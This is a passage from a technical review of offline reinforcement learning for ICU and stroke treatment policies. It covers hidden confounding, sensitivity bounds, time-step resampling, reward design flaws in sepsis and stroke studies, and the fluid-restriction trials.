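The two ranges meet at a $\Gamma$ of about 2.8. This threshold is the *design sensitivity*, the amount of hidden confounding at which a conclusion stops being safe. A researcher who considered only values up to 2 would reach the wrong conclusion from an analysis that looked fairly rigorous, whereas allowing for values up to 3 would correctly lead to no conclusion.

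We can't determine the true $\Gamma$ from the log, so Namkoong and colleagues recommend choosing it with experts, such as the doctors who make the decisions. I don't think 16 is far-fetched for a drug that doctors reserve mainly for the sickest patients, though values around 2 may sound cautious.

 

### Many confounded decisions in a row

Small influences on single decisions can add up to a very large error. Namkoong and colleagues show this with a deliberately simple example, pictured here as a hospital stay. Half of the patients will survive and half will die, whether or not they are treated. At each step, doctors treat 59 percent of the future survivors and 41 percent of the others, because something unrecorded makes the survivors look like better candidates. This corresponds to a $\Gamma$ of 2.

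Among patients who were treated at all $T$ steps, survivors outnumber the others by $\Gamma^{T/2}$ to 1. The estimated survival rate for always treating is therefore

$$\frac{\Gamma^{T/2}}{1+\Gamma^{T/2}},$$

which is 59 percent after one step, 85 percent after five and 99 percent after 13. The estimate for never treating falls to 1 percent over the same 13 steps. Both true values are 50 percent, and unlimited data would not change either estimate.

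The case is close to the worst possible, because the hidden factor stays the same throughout and never affects a measurement. In a real patient, a hidden illness would often affect later recorded measurements. But the case does show why bounds widen so fast. If each step's probability can be wrong by a factor of 2, the product over 13 steps can be wrong by a factor of 8,192, and bounds that wide usually can't show which of two policies is better.

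Namkoong and colleagues therefore develop bounds for stays in which hidden factors affect only one decision, at a known step. Their example is the choice to give antibiotics on arrival, after which they assume that the team follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. For patients who got a different treatment at that step from the one being evaluated, the method estimates pessimistically how they would have done with it. It does this by fitting a prediction of the return that penalizes overestimates $\Gamma$ times as much as underestimates. A cruder method divides every positive weighted return by $\Gamma$ and multiplies every negative one by $\Gamma$.

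They tested both methods in a sepsis simulator with stays of up to five steps, where they could make luckier patients more likely to get antibiotics. With a true $\Gamma$ of 2, standard evaluation exaggerated the benefit of starting antibiotics immediately. The new bounds still showed that antibiotics were better, but the crude bounds were too wide to show this. With a true $\Gamma$ of 5, the new method supported the conclusion for assumed values of $\Gamma$ up to 5.6, while the crude method supported it only up to 1.75.

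In a second simulator, for children with autism who speak very little, standard evaluation ranked the wrong policy higher: starting with a therapist and adding a speech device later for slow responders. Using the device from the start worked better in that version of the simulator. Under the new bounds, a $\Gamma$ of 2 could account for the whole apparent advantage.

These bounds would be hard to apply to the AI Clinician. Doctors reassess fluids and vasopressors at the bedside throughout a stay, so hidden reasons can't plausibly affect only one decision. Extending the method to even two to five confounded decisions creates a harder optimization problem that the paper leaves open. The method also uses importance weights. Namkoong and colleagues found estimation difficult beyond 10 steps, and the AI Clinician's records run to 18 or more.

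### A test with a known answer

The sepsis simulator comes from *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019), which used it to check standard off-policy estimates against the true values. Simulated patients have four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. Doctors can use antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. A patient dies if at least three vital signs are abnormal at once, and goes home once all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose less stable.

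The simulated doctors knew everything, including who had diabetes, and followed the best possible policy except that they deviated at random 5 percent of the time. Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 stays, deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, and learned a new policy from what was left. They treated any action that never occurred in a given state as fatal, and confirmed that the new policy never chose one, so untried actions can't explain what followed.

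Weighted importance sampling and a model fitted to the records both ranked the new policy above the doctors' policy. Oberst and Sontag then ran the new policy on 1,000 new simulated patients, and it did worse than the doctors' policy.

The new policy would stop treatment while a patient's glucose was dangerously low. In the records, patients whose other three vital signs were normal usually went home when treatment stopped, because glucose problems were fairly rare. The doctors could also see glucose and had reason to keep treating when it was abnormal, which would have made stopping look even safer. Oberst and Sontag's test shows that two quite different methods can agree on the wrong answer. It doesn't show how often evaluation fails like this or how much of the error each cause explains, because they set up the policy to do badly, with few patients as well as missing variables.

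Looking at individual patients revealed the flaw. Each recorded stay was simulated again to estimate what would have happened to the same patient, with the same luck, under the new policy. On average, these simulations were as optimistic as the other estimates, but they identified the 10 percent of patients who had died and were predicted to go home under the new policy. In one such case, all five simulated stays ended in a quick discharge, while the patient's full chart included repeated episodes of very low glucose. A clinician reading that chart would see the problem. This kind of review works only if the missing reason is written down somewhere, such as in the notes.

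"The same luck" also requires an assumption that no data can test. Suppose a drug raises survival from 50 to 60 percent. It may save 10 percent of patients and harm nobody, or it may save 50 percent and kill another 40 percent who would have lived without it. Both possibilities produce the same survival rates. With two treatments and two outcomes, Oberst and Sontag's assumption rules out the second, because it implies that a drug that helps on average never harms anyone. This assumption is reasonable for choosing which charts to read, but it would be a strong claim about the effects of vasopressors.

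### Withdrawal of treatment at the end of life

Hidden reasons are hardest to account for when doctors have changed their goal. If a patient is dying and the family agrees that more treatment would only prolong the dying, staff reduce the vasopressors and focus on comfort. The notes may record that conversation, but a learner usually receives vital signs and doses, which show a very sick patient whose dose was lowered and who then died.

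From these records, a program that imitates doctors may learn to give less vasopressor as patients get sicker, while one that maximizes survival may learn that stopping vasopressors is deadly and keep giving them to recovering patients who no longer need them.

Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, call the copying of such patterns *toxic mimicry*. They argue that the standard scores can't detect it. One such score measures how closely a program reproduces the recorded doses, so a program that copies a withdrawal scores well. They instead change a patient's measurements artificially and check whether the recommended dose moves in the direction that the sepsis guidelines imply. One of the two models they tested lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short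 of oxygen, so a rising level usually means that the patient is getting worse. The other model, which used conservative Q-learning and weights for how likely each treatment was, responded consistently.

The first model's response is consistent with it having copied decisions to withdraw treatment, but other unrecorded reasons for treatment decisions, or a poor fit in rare states, could also explain it. A more direct test would be to exclude every patient who had moved to comfort care, retrain the model and see whether the response disappears.

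It is difficult to remove only the patients whose care was withdrawn. The AI Clinician's developers excluded patients who died soon after coming off vasopressors. Their rule misses patients whom doctors took off a ventilator but kept on vasopressors. It also selects patients by their outcome. Suppose 10 patients die soon after coming off vasopressors, eight because doctors had withdrawn care and two because doctors had stopped the drug too early. The rule removes all 10, including the two whose deaths are evidence that stopping too early is dangerous.

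A sensitivity analysis wouldn't help much either. If doctors stop vasopressors for 90 percent of comfort-care patients at a given step and for 5 percent of other patients who look the same in the data, $\Gamma$ is 171. Bounds that allow for a $\Gamma$ this large will rarely favor one policy over another. Recording the change of plan and when it happened would be much more useful.

### Treatments that seem to come before their causes

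Researchers can also turn recorded measurements into a confounder by losing the order of events. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 70 at 8:00. At 9:00 it drops to 50, a doctor starts norepinephrine, and by 9:30 it is 72, where it stays. The average from 8:00 to noon is about 69, above the usual target of 65. A four-hour summary therefore describes a patient with normal blood pressure who received a vasopressor. Jeter and colleagues raised this objection to the AI Clinician in 2019 and warned that a program could learn from such records to give vasopressors to patients whose pressure is normal.

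The summary is complete only at noon, three hours after the doctor acted. It includes the drug's effect, so some of the drug's benefit looks like part of the patient's condition before treatment. Suppose a second patient has a steady pressure of 69 and gets no drug. The two patients look alike on this measure, but only the first had a crisis. If patients like the first die more often, the drug will seem to be the cause. The pressure before treatment is the confounder, and averaging has hidden it. A program used at the bedside would also be solving a different problem from the one it was trained on, because the average up to noon isn't available at 9:00.

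Pairing each summary with the treatment given in the next window would keep decisions from depending on later information, but it can leave the reason for a decision out of the summary. In the example, the norepinephrine started at 9:00 would be paired with the summary for 4:00 to 8:00, when the pressure was fine. The drop to 50 would fall in the same window as the drug and look like a result of it.

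Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, looked for this reversal in the records of intensive-care patients on continuous insulin. When a glucose measurement and the change in insulin rate that followed it fell in the same window, summarizing reversed their apparent order more than 70 percent of the time. Reversals were already common with one-hour windows and became more common with wider ones. Averaging also hid many episodes of very low or very high glucose and merged separate insulin decisions into one. Moving the treatment to the next window prevents later measurements from being used to explain it, but a window longer than a doctor's reaction time will still often contain both a decision and the reason for it.

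### What the resampling experiments found

Frost and colleagues then tested how such summaries affect a learned policy. They used a type 1 diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies before human trials. It has 30 virtual patients, and they changed it so that decisions came at irregular intervals. A program trained by trial and error in the simulator stood in for a competent clinician and produced the log.

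They prepared four versions of this log. One kept the original timing, one divided the log into 10-minute steps with a decision at each, and two summarized it in windows of two or four hours. They trained three algorithms (imitation, IQL and conservative Q-learning) on every version and ran the resulting policies in the simulator.

IQL and conservative Q-learning clearly outperformed the simulated clinician when trained on data with the original timing. With four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician, and up to 60 percent worse than policies trained on the original log. Fitted Q-evaluation did not detect this decline, because with two- and four-hour windows it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. Its predictions for IQL and conservative Q-learning were fairly accurate on the original and 10-minute versions.

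This probably happened because the evaluation used the same summaries as the training. If averaging makes a harmful dose look beneficial, the learner will choose that dose and the evaluation will rate it highly. Testing on held-out patients wouldn't help, because their records would contain the same distortion.

The 10-minute version has no averaging, but most policies trained on it still failed to beat the clinician. Frost and colleagues suggest that these policies chose doses as if they could correct them within 10 minutes, when a dose might run for much longer. Splitting one two-hour infusion into 12 decisions also gives a policy 12 chances to make an error. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026), an earlier version of the work, reports similar losses in a simple game where a program has to walk around lava. The losses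 persisted when decisions came at regular intervals, so irregular timing during use can't be the whole explanation.

Their proposed remedy is to keep the original intervals and tell the learner how long each one lasted. If $\tau$ is the time until the next decision and $r$ is the reward collected in the meantime, the learner's target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma^{\tau} \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a').$$

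Working out when each decision was made is harder with hospital records than in a simulator. When a nurse changes an insulin rate, the record shows when, but if a doctor looks at a patient and decides to leave the rate alone, there may be no entry, and researchers have to guess when that decision took place.

The size of the effect may also differ in real hospitals. The simulated intervals were random, but doctors act sooner when a patient is in trouble, so real timing carries information that the simulated timing didn't. Frost and colleagues also tested only algorithms that don't model how patients respond to treatment, whereas the AI Clinician depends on such a model. The finding is still a concern for the field, because 43 of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed had resampled their data, and 45 relied entirely on retrospective evaluation.

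### Shorter time steps

If four hours is too long, researchers could use shorter steps. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same sepsis patients from the Boston hospital. The study paired each summary with the treatment in the next window, and defined dose levels per hour so that the same level meant the same intensity at every step size.

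Hourly and four-hour policies need different test data, which complicates comparing them. Sun and Tang therefore evaluated each policy on data with the other step sizes too. To test a four-hour policy on hourly data, they repeated its recommendation four times. To test an hourly policy on four-hour data, they also had to repeat its first recommendation, because the four-hour summary doesn't contain the measurements the policy would have used an hour later. This puts hourly policies at a disadvantage on four-hour data.

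The ranking of time-step sizes depended on how the policies were trained. The training method, batch-constrained learning, needs a model of what doctors usually do. With a fixed model based on similar patients, policies with one- and two-hour steps did best overall and were the most stable. The pattern was different with a neural network model.

All of these scores come from weighted importance sampling, with no trial or simulator to check them against. Shorter steps also make that method less reliable. With one-hour steps, the weight for a patient with an 80-hour record is a product of 80 ratios, compared with 20 for four-hour steps. Sun and Tang capped the weights to limit this problem, which introduces some bias. Their results are good evidence that the step size affects which policy looks best, but weaker evidence that patients would do better under hourly decisions. Because vasopressors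 work within minutes, an hourly summary can also combine a drop in blood pressure and the drug given in response into the same window.

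## Rewards that do not measure what treatment is for

Even with an enormous hospital log that records the reason for every decision and the exact time of every dose, a learner could get a bad policy by maximizing the wrong reward. *Reward misspecification* means that the reward differs from what the people concerned want treatment to achieve. A reward can omit something they value, or it can use a proxy that stops tracking the goal once a policy optimizes it. Researchers often discuss these faults together with a separate problem: a correct reward may come too rarely to show which decisions led to it.

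### Omissions, proxies and sparse outcomes

The AI Clinician's reward depends only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days, with +100 for survival and −100 for death. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients survive on treatment A, and all 80 go home able to look after themselves. On treatment B, 82 survive, but 20 of them will need care for the rest of their lives. A averages 60 and B averages 64, so a learner will choose B. Some patients would choose B too, but the reward ranks B higher even for those who wouldn't. It also ignores pain and whether the patient wanted intensive care at all. In their reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues defended 90-day survival as "what matters to patients", and it does matter to nearly all of them, but other things matter to them too. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* derives its reward from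 clinicians' notes because measurements and doses often fail to show how a patient is recovering or how burdensome the treatment is.

Designers can add a missing value as an extra term, but they must then decide how much it is worth. Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points for each hazardous decision when they retrained the AI Clinician. On the ±100 scale, that penalty equals 15 percentage points of survival, so, ignoring the discount, a learner would lower survival by up to that much to avoid one hazardous decision. The penalty is hard to defend as a preference, since the main reason to avoid these decisions is that they may kill the patient. It makes more sense as a correction for a model that underestimates the danger.

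A *proxy*, such as urine output, is a measurable stand-in for the goal of treatment. In hospital records, patients who produce more urine tend to do better, partly because healthy kidneys produce urine. But large volumes of fluid can also raise urine output without making the kidneys healthier, so the correlation may not hold under a policy trained to increase urine output.

Researchers sometimes choose a proxy because nobody recorded the real goal. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) trained ventilator policies for Covid-19 patients. They wanted to reward quality of life but had too little data from after discharge, so they used the length of the intensive-care stay. A short stay can mean a quick recovery, an early death or a premature discharge. Their reward also counted deaths and where patients went after the hospital,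 which should reduce this ambiguity.

The AI Clinician's survival reward is *sparse*, meaning that it comes only once, after up to 20 steps of dosing two drugs. If the better of two doses at one step raises survival from 80 to 82 percent, the average return rises by 4 points on the ±100 scale, while the returns of individual patients have a standard deviation of about 80. The difference would reach twice its standard error only with roughly 3,200 patients on each dose. The Boston data contain about 13 steps for each combination of state and action. The fitted model makes better use of them than a direct comparison would, because it also uses other patients' data to estimate what usually follows the next state, but the effects of most single doses will still be far too small to detect.

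More data would help when the reward is sparse, but when the reward leaves out part of what treatment is for, or measures it with a bad proxy, more data would only lead the learner to the wrong policy more reliably.

### The sepsis rewards in use

*Position*, the large comparison by Luo and colleagues, uses three rewards on the same patients. The simplest is the AI Clinician's ±100 reward, but based on survival to discharge instead of survival to 90 days. They made that change on clinical advice, to tie the outcome more closely to the treatment. The change also means a patient who dies a week after discharge counts as a success.

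The second reward uses lactate and the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24. Writing $S_t$ for the SOFA score and $\ell_t$ for lactate in mmol/L, each step earns

$$r_t=-0.025\cdot\mathbf{1}\{S_{t+1}=S_t>0\}-0.125\,(S_{t+1}-S_t)-2\tanh(\ell_{t+1}-\ell_t),$$

and the last step adds 15 for survival or −15 for death. The function tanh levels off at ±1, so no single change in lactate can earn or cost more than 2 points.

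Under these weights, a fall in lactate of 1 mmol/L adds 1.52 points to the reward, about as much as a 12-point fall in the SOFA score, which is half the scale. Apart from the final outcome, the reward therefore depends mostly on lactate. The lactate term can also add points when lactate ends where it started. If lactate rises by 4 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four, the rise subtracts 2.0 points and the falls add 6.1, for a net gain of about 4. The SOFA term doesn't have this problem, because equal rises and falls cancel.

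The third reward uses NEWS2, an early-warning score based on vital signs such as breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature. Luo and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and subtract it at every step, with a further −1 if the patient dies. A death therefore adds the same penalty as one step at the worst possible score. That is itself a weight, and a strange one, though they say their method removes the need to tune weights between the parts of the reward. A patient who has a score of 0.6 for two steps and then dies gets a return of about −2.2, which is higher than the return of about −5.0 for a patient who recovers over 18 steps with an average score of 0.3.

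Such cases may not be rare. The doctors' average return under this reward was −4.39, and deaths can account for only about 0.2 of that, so nearly all of it comes from patients' scores while they are alive. No result in *Position* shows a policy hastening death to avoid further penalties, but a policy that did so would get a higher return under this formula.

The two severity scores also treat vasopressors differently. SOFA counts a vasopressor as a sign of failing circulation, so starting one can make the score worse even as the patient's blood pressure recovers. NEWS2 includes blood pressure but not vasopressor use, so a learner could get opposite signals about the same dose from the two scores.

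### How much the reward changes the result

Luo and colleagues trained the same algorithms on each reward. The table gives the weighted importance sampling estimates for all test patients, with the highest score among the learned policies in bold. The rewards have different scales, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Reward | Doctors | Imitation | DQN | CQL | IQL | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
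| Survival | 61.54 | 86.66 | 87.62 | **89.37** | 84.29 | 84.29 |
| SOFA and lactate | 9.47 | **15.49** | 12.41 | 13.84 | 10.24 | 13.34 |
| NEWS2 | −4.39 | −4.22 | **−3.79** | −4.10 | −5.83 | −4.58 |

A different program scores best under each reward, and under SOFA it is the one that merely imitates doctors. Counting wins across all nine measures gives the same three winners. Some of these differences are probably noise, since CQL's score under NEWS2 varied by about 1.4 between training runs, far more than the gap between its score and DQN's. Random doses also score well on these estimates. The doubly robust estimator ranks DQN above the other four programs under all three rewards, but giving every patient the maximum dose also scores highly on it.

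Agreement with doctors is firmer evidence, because it doesn't depend on any estimate of value. DQN's agreement score fell from 0.20 with the survival reward to 0.06 with NEWS2, while CQL's rose from 0.24 to 0.33 and IQL's barely changed. So the choice of reward did affect what some of the algorithms recommend.

The survival reward was also hard to learn from. When Luo and colleagues fitted a model to predict patients' returns, many of its errors were around 100 points, as they would be if it predicted roughly zero for everyone. Errors for the SOFA reward clustered similarly around 15. The NEWS2 reward produced no such cluster because it is spread over every step. NEWS2 was therefore the easiest reward to learn, but it can score a quick death above a slow recovery.

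In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues compared a short-term reward with long-term ones on 7,956 sepsis patients. The short-term reward is the hourly improvement in a patient's predicted odds of surviving 30 days, on a logarithmic scale. Without discounting, these improvements add up to the difference between the last prediction and the first, and the sum does not include whether the patient actually survived. If the model predicts lower odds of survival when blood pressure is low, a drug that raises blood pressure can increase the reward whether or not it helps the patient.

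The long-term rewards combined survival time with the SOFA score at the end of the stay. Policies trained on them recommended high fluid doses more often and varied more between training runs. One policy recommended the highest fluid level 40 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for doctors.

The formula for the long-term reward looks wrong, so this result may not show that long-term goals lead to aggressive treatment. As printed, the formula gives patients who survive a year $\log(1+(24-Y)/C)$, where $Y$ is their final SOFA score and $C$ is a constant. Patients who die earlier get $\log(1+H/8760)$, where $H$ is the number of hours they lived. With $C=100$, which produced the policy just described, a one-year survivor can get at most $\log 1.24$. A patient who dies after 88 days gets the same, and one who dies after eleven months gets three times as much. This may be a misprint,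 since Lu and colleagues write that a large $C$ makes survival time all that matters. The reward also wasn't the only difference, since they trained the long-term policies for fewer steps and selected them by a different method.

Roggeveen and colleagues built a check for this kind of sensitivity. Their reward combined short-term measures of breathing with long-term outcomes, and nobody knew how much each part should count. They trained 69,120 models on 1,118 admissions using six different weightings, and evaluated each with and without a limit on sudden changes in ventilator settings. Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 scored well under the weighting they were trained with, but 44 percent of those did poorly under the other five.

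That is a useful filter, since a policy that looks good only under one arbitrary weighting is a poor candidate for a trial. But changing the weights can't reveal a value that all six versions omit, or a proxy that is misleading in all of them.

### The dispute over short-term targets

Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward the AI Clinician for keeping blood pressure normal. They argued that fluids and vasopressors treat low blood pressure over hours, not the infection that causes it, and that judging these treatments only by survival months later would keep the program from learning how doses affect blood pressure. They added that some of the AI Clinician's own developers had written a separate commentary criticizing the lack of intermediate rewards.

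Komorowski and colleagues replied that they had rewarded only survival because the best blood pressure is unknown and because better short-term numbers can accompany worse survival. They cited trials on blood pressure, urine output and oxygenation as evidence. In their view, doctors already make the mistake of pursuing better short-term numbers when they give too much fluid to improve them.

The evidence in the reply is uneven. It cites blood-pressure trials as a warning just after stating that trials of different pressure targets in sepsis found no difference in mortality. The oxygenation example is much stronger. In that 2000 trial, ventilated patients given larger breaths had better oxygen levels at first, but more of them died, so a learner rewarded for oxygenation would have picked the setting with higher mortality.

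Jeter and colleagues also overstate the problem when they claim that a survival reward prevents the program from learning about blood pressure. Pressure is part of the state. If patients survive more often after their pressure returns to normal, states with normal pressure get higher values, and so do the doses that lead to them. The program then assigns value to pressure exactly as much as it seems to help survival, as it should. But 750 coarse groups and one reward per stay may not be enough to estimate this well. Their complaint is reasonable as a point about sparse data, but rewarding pressure directly would change the goal. If each step with normal pressure earned 1 point, 18 such steps would be worth as much as 9 percentage points of survival.

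Designers can give earlier feedback without changing the goal. Rhee refers to this result, known as *reward shaping*, in the stroke study. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$ that says how promising a state looks, with a value of zero once the stay is over, and add $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to each reward. Over a whole stay these additions sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

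The shaping terms cancel over a stay, except for the one that depends on the starting state, which no policy can influence. Points added when a patient's pressure recovers are subtracted later, at the latest when the stay ends. Every policy's value from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. Neither severity-based reward in *Position* has this form. Shaping preserves only the true ranking of policies, and estimates from a limited log can still change, which matters a great deal for the stroke study.

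### The stroke study

Rhee's August 2026 study of 44,894 stroke patients examined whether a learned policy could choose anti-clotting drugs better than the doctors at 20 South Korean hospitals. There are two treatment decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge. The main outcome is the patient's score three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death.

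Rhee designed 14 rewards. The standard one gives $-\text{mRS}/6$ at the end, where mRS is the score on that scale. It subtracts 0.3 for a death and adds 0.1 for a score of 0 or 1. It also gives a small early reward based on how stroke symptoms change in the first 24 hours, but that measurement is missing for about 80 percent of patients. Another version subtracts a further 0.2 if symptoms get clearly worse within 72 hours.

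Rhee trained policies with conservative Q-learning and used fitted Q-evaluation to compare them with doctors across 15 combinations of data split and random seed. The estimated gain over doctors was +0.0069 ($p=0.048$) with the standard reward and +0.0101 ($p=0.0002$) with the early-worsening penalty. The larger gain is only about 0.06 points on the seven-point disability scale, but its small $p$-value makes it look reliable.

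Rhee suspected that the reward partly reflected how ill patients had been before treatment. A stroke patient with a bad prognosis usually ends up more disabled whatever the doctors do, and also gets different drugs. To test this, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's mRS score from baseline features $x_0$ and subtracted the prediction $\hat f(x_0)$ from the actual score, making the final reward $-(\text{mRS}-\hat f(x_0))/6$. This reward is positive only when a patient does better than predicted. After Rhee adjusted the early-worsening penalty in the same way, the estimated gain was +0.0025 ($p=0.291$).

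Rhee used a *2×2 design* to find out which change mattered. This design tests neither change, each change alone, and both together, so researchers can see the effect of each change and whether that effect depends on the other.

| | No early-worsening penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcome | +0.0069 | +0.0101 |
| Outcome minus prediction | +0.0033 | −0.0065 |

Subtracting the prediction lowers the estimate by 0.0036 without the penalty and by 0.0166 with it. Rhee reports an average effect of −0.0101 and an interaction, the difference between the two effects, of −0.0130. The paper describes the second change as subtracting a prediction from the penalty, but its numbers match the presence or absence of the penalty. Rhee concludes that the apparent gain came from *reward-embedded confounding*, meaning that the reward contained the patients' prognosis.

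### What the E-value adds

Rhee also argues that a common check for hidden confounding would have missed the problem. The *E-value* is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an observed effect. For an observed risk ratio $RR$ above 1,

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

If treated patients recover twice as often as others, $E$ is about 3.4. A hidden factor weaker than that couldn't produce the whole difference.

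Rhee reports an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of +0.0101, which would normally indicate a very robust result. Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't produce the risk ratio that an E-value requires, so Rhee made one by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential. This gives a risk ratio of about 9.4 for an improvement of 0.06 points in disability. An E-value should depend on the size of the effect, but dividing by the standard error makes it depend on the precision of the estimate too. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably gives too high a value. Treating all 15 estimates as independent, instead of only the three random seeds, raises the E-value to 302.

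A more common conversion for continuous outcomes divides the effect by the outcome's standard deviation, multiplies by 0.91 and takes the exponential. The standard deviation in these patients is 1.7 points, which gives a risk ratio of about 1.03 and an E-value of about 1.2. A very weak hidden factor could then explain the gain, and the estimate would have failed the check instead of passing it.

### What subtracting a prognosis can change

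Rhee's explanation also has a problem with the algebra. Let $b(x_0)$ be any prediction that uses only features known before the first decision, and let $G$ be a patient's return. For any policy $\pi$, and for any two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$,

$$V_{\text{new}}^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_\pi[G-b(x_0)]=V^\pi-\mathbb{E}[b(x_0)],$$

$$V_{\text{new}}^{\pi_1}-V_{\text{new}}^{\pi_2}=V^{\pi_1}-V^{\pi_2}.$$

The same patients arrive whichever policy will treat them, so the average prognosis is the same for both policies and cancels when they are compared. Discounting doesn't change this, because every patient has two steps. The prognosis can therefore make up most of the reward and still contribute nothing to the true difference between the policies. If the estimated difference changes, either the estimates are wrong or something else changed too.

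The new final reward also drops the 0.3 for deaths and the 0.1 for good recoveries, which changes the goal. But this would explain the whole fall of 0.0166 in the right-hand column only if the learned policy prevented deaths in 5.5 percent of patients, produced good recoveries in an additional 17 percent of patients, or achieved some mixture of the two. Such large benefits are very unlikely when the total estimated gain is so small. Rhee also seems to have trained a new policy for each reward, so the comparisons may be between different policies.

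The prediction may also use information from after baseline. It uses the cause of the stroke, which doctors settle only at discharge. The appendix also lists disability at discharge and length of stay among the variables Rhee removed from the policy's inputs, but not among those removed from the prediction model's inputs. If the model used them, it could have subtracted some of the real benefit of treatment in the acute phase.

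One pair of rewards gives a cleaner test. They have the same final reward and differ only in whether a baseline prediction is subtracted from the early-worsening penalty, so the true difference between two fixed policies must be the same under both. The estimated differences were −0.0065 and +0.0025. The gap of 0.0090 is nearly as large as the gain the study set out to explain. Rhee reports that this gap isn't statistically significant ($p=0.279$), which fits the view that the method can't reliably measure effects this small.

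The one-year results support the same conclusion. For 35,744 patients with longer follow-up, the estimated gain was +0.0133 ($p=0.001$) when Rhee subtracted the average outcome of all patients, and −0.0004 when Rhee subtracted each patient's predicted outcome. By the definitions given, nothing else in the final reward changed. The small $p$-value reflects only agreement among 15 overlapping analyses of the same patients, which could all share the same bias.

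Subtracting a prognosis can still help by correcting a biased estimate of a treatment's effect. In the earlier example of 200 patients, treating everyone instead of nobody would lower mortality by 7.5 percentage points, but a learner without data on severity estimates that treatment is harmful. Suppose a separate model has that data and predicts 52 percent mortality for the severely ill and 9 percent for the mildly ill. Treated patients have 2.4 fewer deaths per 100 than it predicts, and untreated patients have 2.4 more. Treatment now appears to lower mortality by 4.8 points, while the true benefit is still 7.5.

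Something similar could have happened in the stroke study, since the prediction model used 743 features and the policy's state only 421. The prediction may have supplied information about prognosis that fitted Q-evaluation lacked or used badly. If so, the problem was ordinary confounding or a poorly fitting model, and a reward that depends on prognosis made it worse. The correction also has a drawback, since it recovered only 4.8 of the 7.5 points in the example. Rhee estimates that the stroke predictions could hide up to 27 percent of a treatment effect in this way.

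Rhee's practical conclusion is therefore better supported than the explanation. The study gives no good reason to believe that the learned policy beats doctors, because the estimated gain disappears under changes that shouldn't affect it. Other researchers could test their own evaluations by keeping both policies fixed, subtracting a prediction based only on baseline features, and evaluating again. Any change in the estimated difference between the policies would be error.

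The study has one author, an employee of a medical AI company, and uses one registry from large hospitals that follow guidelines closely. Other researchers can't check the patient-level results without access to the registry. The treatment problem is barely sequential, because 98.3 percent of the recorded features hardly change between the two decisions. The errors could be much larger or smaller for sepsis, which involves many steps and rapidly changing measurements.

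The test wouldn't show whether three-month disability was the right thing to reward. Rhee points out that anti-clotting drugs mainly prevent another stroke and do less to help patients recover from the last one. A policy could therefore prevent strokes for years and receive little reward. For this reason, Rhee also examined new strokes within three months in 32,583 patients. None of three treatment comparisons showed a significant reduction in strokes caused by clots, though patients on two antiplatelet drugs died slightly less often. Three months is a short time to detect a reduction in strokes, and the analysis compared individual treatments rather than comparing the learned policy with the doctors' policy.

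## What randomised trials say about policies learned from records

Nearly all the evidence for learned sepsis policies comes from the same kind of records they were learned from. Randomised trials can provide an independent check because they assign treatments at random, so hidden differences between patients tend to balance out across the groups. Three large trials have tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice, to give less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors did, but none tested the policy itself.

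### Less fluid for everyone

Meyhoff, Hjortrup and colleagues (2022) reported the first of these trials, CLASSIC, in *Restriction of Intravenous Fluid in ICU Patients with Septic Shock*. It compared restricted fluid with standard care in 31 intensive-care units in eight European countries, according to REBEL EM's *The CLASSIC Trial*. Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe CLOVERS in *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension*. In that trial, doctors also started vasopressors earlier in the low-fluid group, as they did in ARISE FLUIDS, the newest trial, by Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026).

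| | CLASSIC | CLOVERS | ARISE FLUIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,554 | 1,563 | 1,000 |
| Setting | Intensive care | Mostly emergency departments | Emergency departments |
| Median fluid after assignment, low vs. high group | 1.8 vs. 3.8 L in intensive care | 1.3 vs. 3.4 L in 24 hours | 1.1 vs. 2.2 L in 24 hours |
| Main outcome, low vs. high group | 42.3% vs. 42.1% died within 90 days | 14.0% vs. 14.9% died before going home, within 90 days | 76 vs. 76 days alive and out of hospital (median, of 90) |

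The treatments did differ between groups. In CLOVERS, 59 percent of the low-fluid group received vasopressors in the first 24 hours, compared with 37 percent of the high-fluid group. A monitoring board stopped that trial after 1,563 of a planned 2,320 patients because the trial was unlikely to show a benefit. In ARISE FLUIDS, fluid on the lungs was less common in the low-fluid group (0.6 against 5.0 percent). A clinician commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal noted that mortality in ARISE FLUIDS was slightly higher with early vasopressors, though not significantly. The main outcome could easily miss this difference because a few extra deaths hardly change a median.

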